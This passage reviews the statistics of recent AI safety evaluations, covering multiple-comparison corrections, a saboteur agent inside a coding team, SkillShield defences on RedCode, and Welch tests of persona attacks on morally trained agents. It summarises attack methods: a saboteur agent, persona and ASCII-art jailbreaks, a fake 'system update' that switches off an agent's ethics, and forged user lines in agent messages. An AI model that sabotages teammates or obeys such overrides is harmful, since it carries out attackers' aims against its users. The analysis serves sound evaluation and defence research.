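| 1 | Qwen 27B | 64 / 0 | < 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | Qwen 9B | 37 / 2 | < 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Gemma 12B | 33 / 3 | < 10⁻⁶ | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | Gemma 27B | 33 / 4 | < 10⁻⁵ | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | Qwen 2B | 22 / 5 | 0.0011 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
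| 6 | Qwen 4B | 24 / 9 | 0.0090 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | Gemma 4B | 16 / 32 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8–10 | Three smallest models | 4 / 3 in total | 1.000 each | 0.005 | 0.0167 to 0.05 | 0.040 to 0.050 |

The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. With ten tests the threshold is 0.005, and five results meet it. At this threshold, each test of a true null hypothesis has at most a 0.5% chance of giving a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive among the ten tests cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is at most 5%.

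This reasoning holds whether or not the tests are independent. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) makes the common mistake of saying that Bonferroni "assumes independent tests", and rejects it partly for that reason. Overlap between tests only makes the correction stricter than necessary. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation, where the tests overlapped, it brought the family-wise error rate down to 4.2%.

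The Holm correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8 and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and that result and all later ones are non-significant. The sixth p-value, 0.0090, is below its threshold of 0.05/5, but the seventh is above its own, so six results remain significant.

Holm's method keeps the family-wise error rate within 5% even though its thresholds rise. Suppose k of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least k hypotheses remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/k. A false positive can therefore occur only if at least one of these k p-values falls below 0.05/k, and adding the probabilities as before shows that the chance of this is at most 5%. Holm needs no more assumptions than Bonferroni and never keeps fewer results, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni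 except its simplicity.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/10, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/10 and so on, then keeps the largest p-value that passes and all smaller ones. Ten tests with a cutoff of t produce at most 10t false positives on average, so if k results pass, roughly 10t/k of them are false. The procedure uses the largest cutoff that holds this share to 5%. Here it keeps seven results. Its guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a certain way.

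The seventh result is odd because Gemma 4B solved more problems with a saboteur on the team, but the effect may be real. McAllister and colleagues found that small models often wrote long planning documents instead of code under the ordinary prompts, and they suggest that the more detailed malicious prompt kept the model on task.

The sixth result is fragile for a different reason. McAllister and colleagues used an approximate McNemar test wherever there were at least 25 discordant pairs. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.0135 for Qwen 4B instead of 0.0090, and only five results would then remain significant after Holm's correction.

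Bonferroni and Holm suit a reader who needs to rely on each significant result, for example to decide whether a particular model is safe to deploy. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a reader who wants a list that is mostly right, such as a set of attack types to investigate further. The methods can give very different results. *MemGuard* (2026) compares a memory system for agents with an earlier one in 16 prespecified tests. All 16 results remain significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, but only seven do under Holm. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps every result whenever the largest p-value is below 0.05.

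### The SkillShield comparisons

Coding agents write files and run commands with their developer's privileges, so a harmful request can do immediate damage. SkillShield adds a "security skill" to the agent's system prompt. The skill is a document of up to 10,000 characters with descriptions of threats and instructions to refuse them. An LLM writes it before deployment. In the proactive version, the LLM works from known attacks, and in the reactive version, it works from records of attacks that the undefended agent carried out.

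The operator also chooses whether a skill covers all classes of threat, a group of related classes or a single class. Narrower skills can include more detail, but they are useful only if the operator knows in advance what kind of attack to expect.

Wu and colleagues tested six models on RedCode, a benchmark with two parts. The execution part tests whether agents carry out harmful operations in 27 categories, measured by ASR. The generation part tests whether they write malware from eight families, and an LLM judge scores the severity of the result from 0 to 10. The researchers used half of the cases to write the skills and the other half to test them.

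The five baselines work in different ways. Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2 are classifiers that screen requests before the agent starts. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions. TaskShield and AGrail check the agent's actions before they run. These are the averages over the six models, with a range where the proactive and reactive skills differ or where there was more than one undefended run:

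| Defence | Execution ASR | Malware severity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66–67% | 3.3–3.4 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 67.6% | 3.45 |
| Spotlighting | 64.2% | 2.00 |
| TaskShield | 51.1% | 1.71 |
| AGrail | 43.3% | 1.49 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.7% | 1.40 |
| SkillShield, one skill for all classes | 40.1–43.6% | 0.58–0.70 |
| SkillShield, one skill per class | 10.1–14.5% | 0.42 |

Each significance test compares one version of the single-class skills (proactive or reactive) with one baseline on one model, so each part of the benchmark has 2 × 5 × 6 = 60 tests. Wu and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, with 27 pairs of category averages for execution and eight pairs of family averages for generation.

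Averaging by category is sensible, since the 60 prompts in each execution category are only 15 test cases in four different wordings.

Wu and colleagues treated the five baselines for a given skill version and model as a family, so their Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/5 = 0.01. On execution, 54 of the 60 tests passed, and the six that failed all involved the same model, Nemotron-Nano-9B. On generation, 31 of 60 passed. (The paper describes these results as "p < 0.01 after correction", but 0.01 is the corrected threshold. A p-value adjusted for five tests would be five times as large as the raw one.)

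All of these tests used the single-class skills, which Wu and colleagues treat as an upper bound. Each skill faced only the class of attack it was written for, so SkillShield had information that the baselines lacked. No significance test compares the default skill, which covers all classes, with the baselines. Its reactive version has a slightly lower average ASR than Llama Guard 3 (40.1% against 42.7%), but that average depends heavily on GPT-oss-120B, where the ASR was 7.4%. On the other five models, it averaged 46.7%. The 54 significant results are therefore not evidence that the default skill beats Llama Guard 3 on execution.

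### What eight malware families can show

With eight pairs, the smallest p-value the Wilcoxon test can give is 0.0078. This is below 0.01, the threshold for five tests, so a defence that does better on all eight malware families passes. With seven tests, the threshold would be 0.0071 and no result on malware generation could pass, however large the difference.

| Family of tests | Number of tests | Bonferroni threshold | Pairs needed |
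|---|---|---|---|
| A single comparison | 1 | 0.05 | 6 |
| One skill version on one model, five baselines | 5 | 0.01 | 8 |
| The same for both parts of the benchmark | 10 | 0.005 | 9 |
| All generation comparisons | 60 | 0.00083 | 12 |
| All comparisons in both parts | 120 | 0.00042 | 13 |

If the 60 generation comparisons formed one family, neither Bonferroni nor Holm, whose first step uses the same threshold, would keep any of the 31 significant results. Benjamini-Hochberg would keep all 31. Each must have a p-value of exactly 0.0078, because the next possible value is 0.0156. This is below the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for the 31st smallest of 60 p-values, which is 0.05 × 31/60 = 0.026. The same data can yield no significant results or at least 31, depending on which error rate the researcher controls.

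The execution results are less sensitive. With 27 pairs, the smallest possible p-value is about one in 67 million, which is small enough to pass correction for any realistic number of tests. Benjamini-Hochberg over all 60 tests would keep all 54, because their p-values are all below 0.01 and the threshold at rank 54 is 0.045. How many would pass Bonferroni over the same 60 tests depends on their individual p-values.

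Ties make the problem with eight families worse. If SkillShield and a baseline both score zero on a family, the difference is zero and the Wilcoxon test discards the pair. The lowest p-value the seven remaining pairs can give is 2/128, or 0.0156, which is above the 0.01 threshold. A defence with the best possible scores can therefore miss significance because the baseline tied with it on one family.

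For example, Qwen3-Coder-Next refused all 80 malware requests in the test with the single-class skills and 76 (95%) with TaskShield. The four requests it did not refuse can come from at most four families, so at least four of the eight pairs are ties. The p-value therefore cannot be lower than 2/16, or 0.125, which is not significant even without a correction.

Discarding ties is still reasonable, because a family on which both defences score zero doesn't indicate which is better. A non-significant result, however, doesn't mean that SkillShield had no advantage. In 11 of the 29 non-significant generation results, it did better on every family where the two defences differed, but there were fewer than eight such families. Adding these 11 to the 31 significant results gives 42 comparisons out of 60 in which SkillShield won every family that was not a tie.

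The same limit affects the results under jailbreaks, which rephrase a request to get past a model's refusals. Wu and colleagues repeated the tests with two jailbreaks. The first assigns the model a persona, and the second hides key words in pictures made of text characters. The number of significant generation results fell from 31 to 19 with the first and 12 with the second. The median number of untied families also fell, from eight to six and seven respectively, so at least half of the comparisons under each jailbreak could not have reached 0.01. The drop in significant results may therefore overstate the loss of protection.

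A smaller test in the same paper can be checked by hand. Wu and colleagues tested whether a skill for a group of threats works better when the LLM merges the material step by step or when the single-class skills are simply joined and cut to length. Joining lowered the average ASR from 36.2% to 26.5%. By model, the reductions were 20.6, 19.6, 16.4, 5.0, −4.8 and 1.3 points.

The only negative difference is the second smallest in size, so the sum of the negative ranks is W = 2. Of the 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of signs, three give a sum of 2 or less: no negative differences, only the smallest negative, or only the second smallest negative. Doubling this for a two-sided test gives p = 6/64 = 0.094, which matches the reported value. With six models, the smallest possible p-value is 0.031, and a single negative difference was enough to lose significance. The main text's conclusion that the merging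 procedure "accounts for much of the broader-scope loss" is therefore stronger than this evidence allows.

A significance test can be informative even when the baseline score is zero. Wu and colleagues also measured how often each defence made an agent refuse harmless programming tasks. They ran no significance test on these refusals because every baseline had zero in 731 tasks. Most versions of SkillShield caused at most five refusals, so omitting the test makes little difference for them. But one reactive skill made Qwen3-Coder-Next refuse 16.3% of the tasks, or about 119. A McNemar test would have about 119 discordant pairs, all in the same direction, and the p-value would be extremely small.

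### Narrow and wide families

Wu and colleagues' narrow families suit an operator who runs one model and wants to know whether SkillShield beats the alternatives on it. Results on five other models are irrelevant to that question. Wide families also penalise thorough studies, because each added model or baseline makes the existing results harder to call significant. Researchers could avoid the penalty by splitting the work into several papers, without making any of the evidence stronger.

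The argument for a wide family is that readers see the results together. The 60 execution tests form 12 families, each with a family-wise error rate of up to 5%. If all the null hypotheses were true and the families were independent, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 46%. A reader who picks the most striking of the 60 results has in effect searched all of them, and a correction for five tests doesn't account for that search.

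The total count of significant results is much more reliable than any single result. Sixty tests at a threshold of 0.01 produce at most 0.6 false positives on average, so chance cannot explain 54 significant results, or even 31. On this benchmark, SkillShield's single-class skills are clearly better than these baselines overall. The narrow families leave some doubt only about individual combinations of model and baseline.

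Some claims need no correction for multiple tests. If a researcher claims that a defence beats all five baselines, and requires all five tests to be significant, each test can use the ordinary 5% level. When the claim is false, at least one baseline is as good as the defence, and the test against that baseline has at most a 5% chance of a false positive. A correction is needed when the researcher would make a claim if any one of several tests were significant.

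A wide family of tests usually requires fewer extra cases than its corrected threshold suggests. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests requires about 2.11 times as many cases as a single uncorrected test. By the same calculation, with 80% power, five tests require about 1.5 times as many cases and 60 tests about 2.2 times. An experimenter who can add cases can therefore use the wider family. Adding cases within the eight malware families would not help SkillShield, because the number of pairs would still be eight.

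Several recent studies group tests into families by the claim they support. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), which examines whether models reason without writing their reasoning down, puts the 16 tests behind its main claims in one family and 24 robustness checks in another. Seven of the 16 were significant before the Holm correction and six after it. The test that lost significance, whose p-value rose from 0.046 to 0.461, came from a control task on which the researchers expected no effect.

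Other papers limit their conclusions to what their families of tests support. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) has a primary and a secondary family and claims to control the paper-wide error rate only in the primary one. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) corrects only within each comparison, so it treats patterns across its nine subject domains as descriptive.

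In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, one of the larger studies by number of tests, Leong (2026) registered 115 comparisons of defences against attacks on an agent's memory. Leong excluded seven because the ASR was already zero without a defence. This exclusion doesn't matter when testing whether a defence lowers the ASR, but it can hide cases where a defence raises it. One model's ASR rose from 0% to 100% with a defence in place, although this did not recur after a restart.

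### A saboteur and a fixer

McAllister and colleagues also ran their software team with a sixth agent. In the original team, the QA engineer's report changes nothing, so the saboteur's code is final. In the extended team, a "fixer" rewrites the code whenever the QA engineer reports a problem. They ran both teams with the MetaGPT prompts and with simpler ones that make each agent begin its reply with a fixed phrase.

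With the simpler prompts and no fixer, sabotage lowered Qwen 27B's pass rate from 97.6% to 43.9%. With the fixer, the attacked team solved 97.0% of the problems and the clean team 97.6%. None of the comparisons made with the fixer in place was significant after the Holm correction, for any model or prompt style. McAllister and colleagues write that this confirms the fixer "neutralizes the attack in a statistical sense".

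Two results in the study are significant only before correction. One is for Gemma 4B without a fixer, where the attacked team did better. Its p-value of 0.021 is above Holm's seventh threshold of 0.0125.

The other p-value, 0.031, comes from the same model with the fixer and the simpler prompts. Under sabotage, the team lost six problems and gained none, and the lowest p-value that six discordant pairs can give is 2/2⁶. Because this is the smallest of the ten p-values for that team and prompt style, it would have to be below 0.005 to remain significant after correction.

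The size of the family is unclear. The paper describes a Holm correction over the ten tests within each prompt style, but each style has 20 tests, ten with the fixer and ten without. With a family of 20, the result of 0.031 is still not significant. Among the MetaGPT results, a family of 20 would leave five significant under Holm instead of six, and six under Benjamini-Hochberg instead of seven.

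Correcting for multiple tests protects against false claims of a difference, but it makes false claims of no difference easier, because a stricter threshold leaves more results non-significant. If McAllister and colleagues had added a hundred irrelevant tests to the family, the fixer would have looked even more effective by this standard. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* says of its own controls that a non-significant result after correction "is not an equivalence result". A claim of equivalence requires a maximum acceptable loss, fixed in advance, and evidence that the true loss is below it.

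The tests with the fixer could not detect moderate losses. For any of the ten to be significant, at least one model had to lose nine of the 164 problems (5.5 percentage points) and gain none, since 2/2⁹ is 0.0039 and 2/2⁸, or 0.0078, is too large. Gemma 12B lost 11 and gained three, a fall of 4.9 points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 9 points. The stricter exact test gives p = 0.057. This result is compatible with a loss that most developers would care about.

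With the simpler prompts, the direction of the results also suggests that some damage remained. Six models did worse under attack, four showed no change and none did better. If decreases and increases were equally likely, the chance of all six changes going in the same direction would be 2/64, or 0.031. Over all ten models, 27 problems went from solved to failed under sabotage and five went from failed to solved, which gives an exact McNemar p-value of about 0.0001. The McNemar test treats results for the same problem on different models as independent, which is not quite right, and both calculations test a pattern that was already visible in the data. They give good reason to doubt the claim of neutralisation, but confirming the remaining damage would require a new experiment.

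Averaged over the ten models, sabotage lowered the pass rate by an estimated 14.0 points without the fixer and 1.3 points with it, so the fixer prevented about nine-tenths of the loss. With the MetaGPT prompts, the attacked team with a fixer lost 50 problems and gained 67, so there is no sign of an overall loss. The conclusion that the fixer removed most of the damage would have been well supported. For Qwen 27B with the simpler prompts, where the team lost one problem in 164, the data rule out a loss of much more than 3 points.

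### Choosing the comparisons in advance

Readers can't correct for tests they don't know about. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. If the treatment does nothing, three independent tests have a 14% chance of at least one false positive, but the published p-value looks as if it came from a single test.

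Agent experiments make this kind of selection easy because another run is cheap. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. The versions differed in model, prompt, questions and treatment of outliers, among other things. Depending on the version, LLMs showed strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. A researcher could have reported only three models that agreed and called the finding robust.

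Vaccaro wants researchers to publicly register their hypotheses, main outcome, statistical test and decision rule before they collect data. They would also list every model and prompt they plan to test, and report the results for all of them. They could still do exploratory work if they labelled it as such. She is mainly concerned with behavioural experiments, and considers ordinary benchmarks less vulnerable because their test cases and metrics are fixed. Robustness studies fall between the two. RedCode, for example, fixes the harmful requests, but researchers still choose the models, the baselines, the jailbreaks and the version of the defence to test.

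Vaccaro argues that the low cost of experiments is the reason to register them, since expense no longer discourages researchers from trying many versions. This is a reply to the objection that registration has little value when anyone can repeat an experiment for a dollar. Published code doesn't show how many versions the researchers tried, because it reproduces only the one they kept.

A more serious objection is that researchers can search for a procedure that gives the result they want and only then register it. Vaccaro's template therefore asks how many prompts and models they tried during development, though they could still lie. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stronger safeguard, in which researchers fix their procedure and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. This prevents them from tuning the procedure to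 that model. The safeguard is imperfect, because four of the six later models in the paper's experiments still had at least one configuration that would have produced the desired result.

Some agent studies already fix their comparisons in advance. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a study of tool design for agents, applies Holm's correction to seven primary comparisons and Benjamini-Hochberg to comparisons on individual models. The researchers fixed this plan before looking at the combined results but did not register it publicly. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) preregisters a requirement that its method of managing an agent's memory reduce harm by at least 10 percentage points, with p below 0.05, without lowering task accuracy by more than 3 points. The 10-point minimum prevents a tiny but statistically significant improvement from counting as success.

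For SkillShield, the natural primary comparison would have been the default skill against Llama Guard 3, the strongest baseline. Writing a plan would also have shown, before any agent ran, the limits of testing on eight malware families. A single primary comparison needs only p < 0.05, so the result would still be significant (p = 0.031) if two families were ties and the other six all favoured the same side.

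## Five attacks on ethically trained agents, tested one by one

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) tested five attacks separately on agents with and without moral training, then compared which attacks had significant effects on each. On two of the three models, all five attacks had significant effects on agents without the training, and only one had a significant effect on agents with it. Comparing lists of significant results can't show how much the training helped. On the third model, the comparison makes the training look harmful, though the scores give almost no evidence of harm.

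### Agents, attacks and scores

Singh compared four agents built on each of three open models: Google's Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-2-9B, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The base agent had no extra training. The other three learned by playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.

The selfish agent is a useful control because it played the same game as the other two but received only the game's payoffs as its reward. The action-trained agent ("Tennant" in the paper) also received a reward based on a moral judgment of its moves. The reasoning-trained agent ("RLMR") received the payoffs plus a score from another LLM, which judged the agent's written moral reasoning.

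Singh then tested the agents on 30 short scenarios. In one, a poor family needs medicine for a sick child but can't pay, while a wealthy customer waits impatiently. Each scenario offers four choices, which Singh's group had rated from 0 to 1 for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness. The agent's score is the average of the five ratings for its choice, so a lower score means a more ethical choice. The group did not measure whether other raters would agree with its ratings.

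In the attacked condition, the attacker adds a persona to the agent's system message:

- The pragmatic persona believes that rigid moral principles cause more suffering than they prevent.
- The authority persona is a famous economist who has "proven" that moral reasoning is a bias.
- The fiction persona is Lord Varys, a schemer from *Game of Thrones*.
- The override persona is a fake system update that switches off the agent's ethics module.
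- The dilemma persona holds that the choice that looks immoral is the ethical one.

### Sixty Welch tests

For each agent and attack, Singh compared the 30 attacked scores with the 30 clean scores using Welch's t-test:

t = (mean attacked score − mean clean score) / √(s²attacked/30 + s²clean/30)

Welch's t-test, unlike Student's unpaired t-test, allows the two sets of scores to have different variances. That is sensible here because an attack that works in some scenarios and fails in others increases the spread of the scores as well as their mean.

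Three models, four agents and five attacks make 60 tests, and 30 of them were significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Agent | Clean score | Mean increase over five attacks (95% interval) | Significant attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | Base | 0.048 | 0.162 ± 0.065 | All five |
| | Selfish | 0.046 | 0.153 ± 0.066 | All five |
| | Action-trained | 0.035 | 0.032 ± 0.040 | Fiction |
| | Reasoning-trained | 0.032 | 0.031 ± 0.037 | Fiction |
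| Gemma 9B | Base | 0.050 | 0.180 ± 0.066 | All five |
| | Selfish | 0.083 | 0.134 ± 0.072 | All five |
| | Action-trained | 0.072 | 0.046 ± 0.056 | Fiction |
| | Reasoning-trained | 0.067 | 0.061 ± 0.053 | Fiction |
| Llama 8B | Base | 0.086 | 0.046 ± 0.077 | None |
| | Selfish | 0.069 | 0.071 ± 0.065 | Pragmatic, fiction, override |
| | Action-trained | 0.065 | 0.043 ± 0.057 | Fiction, override |
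| | Reasoning-trained | 0.072 | 0.027 ± 0.054 | Fiction |

(The paper's main text states that no single attack was significant on Llama, but its own table of tests marks six.)

Singh concludes from the Gemma rows that moral training "renders most attacks ineffective". This conclusion contains two claims: that attacks have less effect on morally trained agents than on the others, and that most attacks have no effect on morally trained agents. The 60 tests establish neither claim, because each test compares one agent with itself.

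Singh did not correct the 60 tests for multiple comparisons and warns readers about this. Chance alone would produce about three significant results, so many of the 30 significant effects must be real. A Holm correction over all 60 tests would probably make the fiction attack's effect on both morally trained 27B agents non-significant, although the attack roughly quadruples their scores. Anyone who read the corrected table as a list of attacks that work would then conclude that these agents resist all five attacks.

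The Welch test also treats the two conditions as independent samples, although the agents faced the same 30 scenarios in both. A paired t-test on the 30 differences was possible, as Singh acknowledges by calling the intervals a "conservative unpaired estimate".

Pairing may help less here than it does when comparing two agents under attack, because an agent that behaves well in nearly every clean scenario has clean scores that vary little. Suppose the attacked scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 and a correlation of 0.5 with the clean scores. Pairing reduces the variance of the difference by 48% if the clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, but by only 24% if their standard deviation is 0.05. Still, a paired test might have made some of the non-significant results significant, which would have weakened the contrast between the lists.

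### Significant in one agent and not in the other

Suppose an attack lowers one agent's utility by 12 points and another's by 7, each with a standard error of 5. The first drop has t = 2.4 and p ≈ 0.02, and the second has t = 1.4 and p ≈ 0.16. It looks as if the attack harms only the first agent.

The two falls differ by 5 points. If the estimates are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √(5² + 5²) = 7.1. This gives t = 0.7 and p of about 0.48, so there is no good evidence that the attack harms one agent more than the other.

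The problem extends beyond p-values that fall just either side of the arbitrary 0.05 threshold. Gelman (2019), in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, compares a p-value of 0.2, which most researchers would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which they would consider strong evidence. Their z-scores are 1.28 and 2.81. If they come from two identical experiments, the difference of 1.53 has a standard error of √2, which puts it only about 1.1 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than a quarter of the time.

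Researchers in other fields often make this mistake. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals and found 157 that needed to compare two effects. In 78 of these, the researchers tested the difference between the effects, and in the other 79 they compared significance levels instead at least once. The error does not always lead to a wrong conclusion. In about a third of the cases, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues were convinced that the missing test would have been significant.

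Singh's results for the fiction attack show how misleading the comparison can be:

| Model | Increase for base agent | Increase for reasoning-trained agent | Reduction with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | 0.217 (p < 0.001) | 0.093 (p < 0.01) | 0.124 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.196 (p < 0.001) | 0.221 (p < 0.001) | −0.025 |
| Llama 8B | 0.069 (not significant) | 0.079 (p < 0.05) | −0.010 |

On Llama, the attack is significant only for the trained agent, but the two agents' increases differ by only 0.010. The reasoning applied to the Gemma models would lead to the conclusion that training made Llama vulnerable to fiction, which such a small difference doesn't support. The base agent's result is probably non-significant because its scores vary more, as its wider interval in the first table suggests. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing a manuscript* (Makin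 and Orban de Xivry, 2019) simulates the same situation with two groups that have equal means but different variances, and only the less variable group differs significantly from zero.

The opposite problem occurs in the 27B row, where the attack has a significant effect on both agents. A list of significant results would therefore show no benefit from training, even though the increase is less than half as large in the trained agent.

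### Testing the difference in differences

To find out whether training changes an attack's effect, one has to estimate the difference in differences, which is the attack's effect on one agent minus its effect on the other. With the same scenarios in all four cells, the calculation begins within each scenario:

d = (attacked − clean) for the base agent − (attacked − clean) for the trained agent

Suppose the base agent's score in one scenario rises from 0.10 to 0.70 under attack, while the trained agent's rises from 0.10 to 0.20. Then d is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. The 30 scenarios give 30 values of d, and the test is an ordinary paired t-test on them. A test of all five attacks together uses each agent's average score across the five attacks in each scenario.

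Readers can't run this test from published averages and standard errors for the four cells. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues explain that those standard errors don't reflect the correlation between repeated measurements of the same subjects, which here are the scenarios. A paper should therefore publish either the score for every scenario or the mean and standard error of d.

A regression with an interaction term estimates the same quantity. For one attack and two agents, the model is

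score = β₀ + β₁ × attacked + β₂ × trained + β₃ × attacked × trained

where "attacked" and "trained" are each 0 or 1. The attack raises the base agent's score by β₁ and the trained agent's by β₁ + β₃, so β₃ is the change that comes with training. For the fiction attack on the 27B agents, β₀ = 0.048, β₁ = 0.217, β₂ = −0.016 and β₃ = −0.124. They add up to 0.125, the trained agent's score under attack.

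For five attacks, the model has five "attacked" variables and five interaction terms. A joint test of whether all five interactions are zero shows whether training changes the effect of any attack, and the individual coefficients then show which ones. This also accounts for the clean scores that all five comparisons share. If the base agent did unusually well in the clean condition by chance, all five attacks would look more harmful than they are.

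The regression should compute standard errors with each scenario's 12 scores (two agents in six conditions, clean and five attacks) as one group, or cluster. Treating all 360 scores as independent ignores the pairing. Because every scenario appears in every condition, ignoring the pairing usually makes the standard errors of the differences too large, and the test may miss a real effect. For a single attack, clustering gives almost the same result as the paired t-test on d.

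Researchers usually analyze yes-or-no outcomes with logistic regression, which measures effects in odds instead of percentage points. The two scales can rank the same effects differently. If an attack raises one agent's ASR from 5% to 10% and another's from 40% to 55%, the odds roughly double for the first agent and rise by about 83% for the second. The attack's effect is slightly larger on the first agent in odds but three times as large on the second in percentage points. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

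### What Singh's scores support

Singh did not report a test of the difference in differences for these 30 scenarios, but the mean increases and their intervals allow an approximate one. If we treat the two agents' increases as independent, the half-width of the interval for their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared half-widths. For the base and reasoning-trained 27B agents, this half-width is √(0.065² + 0.037²) = 0.075.

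| Model | Base minus reasoning-trained | Selfish minus reasoning-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | 0.131 (0.056 to 0.206) | 0.122 (0.046 to 0.198) |
| Gemma 9B | 0.119 (0.034 to 0.204) | 0.073 (−0.016 to 0.162) |
| Llama 8B | 0.019 (−0.075 to 0.113) | 0.044 (−0.041 to 0.129) |

On the 27B model, there is good evidence that attacks have less effect after moral training. The reasoning-trained agent's scores rose much less than the base agent's (p ≈ 0.001) and much less than the selfish agent's. On the 9B model, the average effect is clearly smaller than for the base agent, but the comparison with the selfish agent is inconclusive, so some of the benefit may come simply from training on the game. The benefit is also limited to four of the five attacks, since the fiction attack works as well on the trained 9B agents as on the untrained one. The Llama results are too imprecise to show whether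 moral training helps.

Singh relies on a similar argument, that the 27B intervals for agents with and without moral training don't overlap. The argument is valid but stricter than necessary. When two independent estimates have equal standard errors, the difference must be 1.41 times as large as a 5% test requires before their intervals stop overlapping.

Overlapping intervals are therefore not evidence that two results are the same. For example, Singh also asked the agents 200 yes-or-no questions from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgment. Without an attack, the base 27B agent answered 78.0% correctly (71.8 to 83.2) and the reasoning-trained agent 66.5% (59.7 to 72.7). The intervals overlap slightly, but an unpaired test of the 11.5-point difference gives p of about 0.01. The training that made this agent harder to corrupt also seems to have made its moral judgments less accurate.

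The claim that most attacks are ineffective against the trained agents needs different evidence, because a non-significant increase may still be real. Four of the attacks raised the reasoning-trained 27B agent's mean score by 0.008 to 0.021. Over 30 scenarios, an increase of 0.02 in the mean adds 0.6 to the total score, which a single bad choice could produce. The data are compatible with attacks that have no effect and with attacks that occasionally cause a serious lapse.

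In a larger and more informative experiment in the same paper, Singh trained more 27B agents with five random seeds and tested them on 205 scenarios. The same four attacks each raised the reasoning-trained agents' scores by less than 0.01, and the average increase over all five attacks was 0.030, compared with 0.175 for the base agent. But these agents had encountered personas in a quarter of their training episodes, including the four they resisted almost completely. Their results therefore can't show that the earlier agents, which had never seen a persona in training, were equally resistant.

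The experiment provides good evidence that the reward matters. Agents that saw the same personas in training but received random rewards were almost as vulnerable as the base agent, with an average increase of 0.168. Singh reports a permutation test with p = 0.003, but says in one passage that it compares the trained agents with the base agent and in another that it compares them with the randomly rewarded agents. Singh also calculates Cohen's d values of about 5 to 30 from averages for each seed. As in the robot study, averaging inflates these values, and Singh rightly relies on the difference in scores instead.

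### The smallest detectable difference

A study's power determines how informative a non-significant result can be. The smallest detectable difference is usually defined as the true difference that a test would detect 80% of the time. In a two-sided 5% test, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. About 80% of estimates fall no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true difference, so the smallest detectable difference is about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

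By this measure, the 30-scenario tests could easily miss attacks that matter. The mean increase for the reasoning-trained 27B agent has a standard error of about 0.018, and the standard error for a single attack is probably at least as large. The smallest detectable increase is then about 0.05, which would more than double the agent's clean score of 0.032.

Llama is a more extreme case. The difference between the base and reasoning-trained agents has a standard error of about 0.048, while the attacks raised the base agent's score by only 0.046 on average. Even if training had eliminated that increase entirely, the test would have detected the improvement only about one time in six. Singh describes the Llama results as underpowered, but is too optimistic in suggesting that the base agent's increase leaves room to detect a two- to threefold change.

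For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers can calculate the smallest detectable difference before running any agent. The standard error of a difference between two unpaired rates near 50% is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n), where n is the number of runs per condition. The smallest detectable difference, 2.8 standard errors, is therefore about 44 percentage points with 20 runs per condition and 20 points with 100. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) gives similar figures of about 43 and 19 points. Halving the smallest detectable difference takes four times as many runs.

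Han studied whether labels on messages from other agents help an agent refuse malicious requests. The weak label only identified the message as coming from another agent, and the strong label also marked its content as untrusted. In half of the runs, the attacker forged a line to make the message appear to come directly from the user. Han ran each of the four combinations 20 times on each of 15 pairings of agent software with a model, for 1,200 runs. The main outcome was the breach rate, the share of runs in which the model failed to refuse.

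Because 20 runs can reveal only very large differences, Han treats results for single pairings as descriptive. A smaller check with 30 runs per condition could detect differences of about 34 percentage points or more. There, the weak label lowered the breach rate by 10.0 points on one agent program and 16.7 on another, with p-values of 0.51 and 0.28. Han takes this result only as a sign of the direction of the label's effect and doesn't conclude that the label failed.

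A difference in differences is harder to detect than a single agent's effect. With equal numbers of runs in each of the four cells, its standard error is √2 times as large, so the smallest detectable difference with 100 runs per cell rises from 19 points to about 27. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) compares an interaction with the main effect, which averages over both agents and so uses all the data. The interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's. If the interaction is also half as large, it is a quarter as many standard errors from zero, and detecting it with the same power takes 4² = 16 times the sample size.

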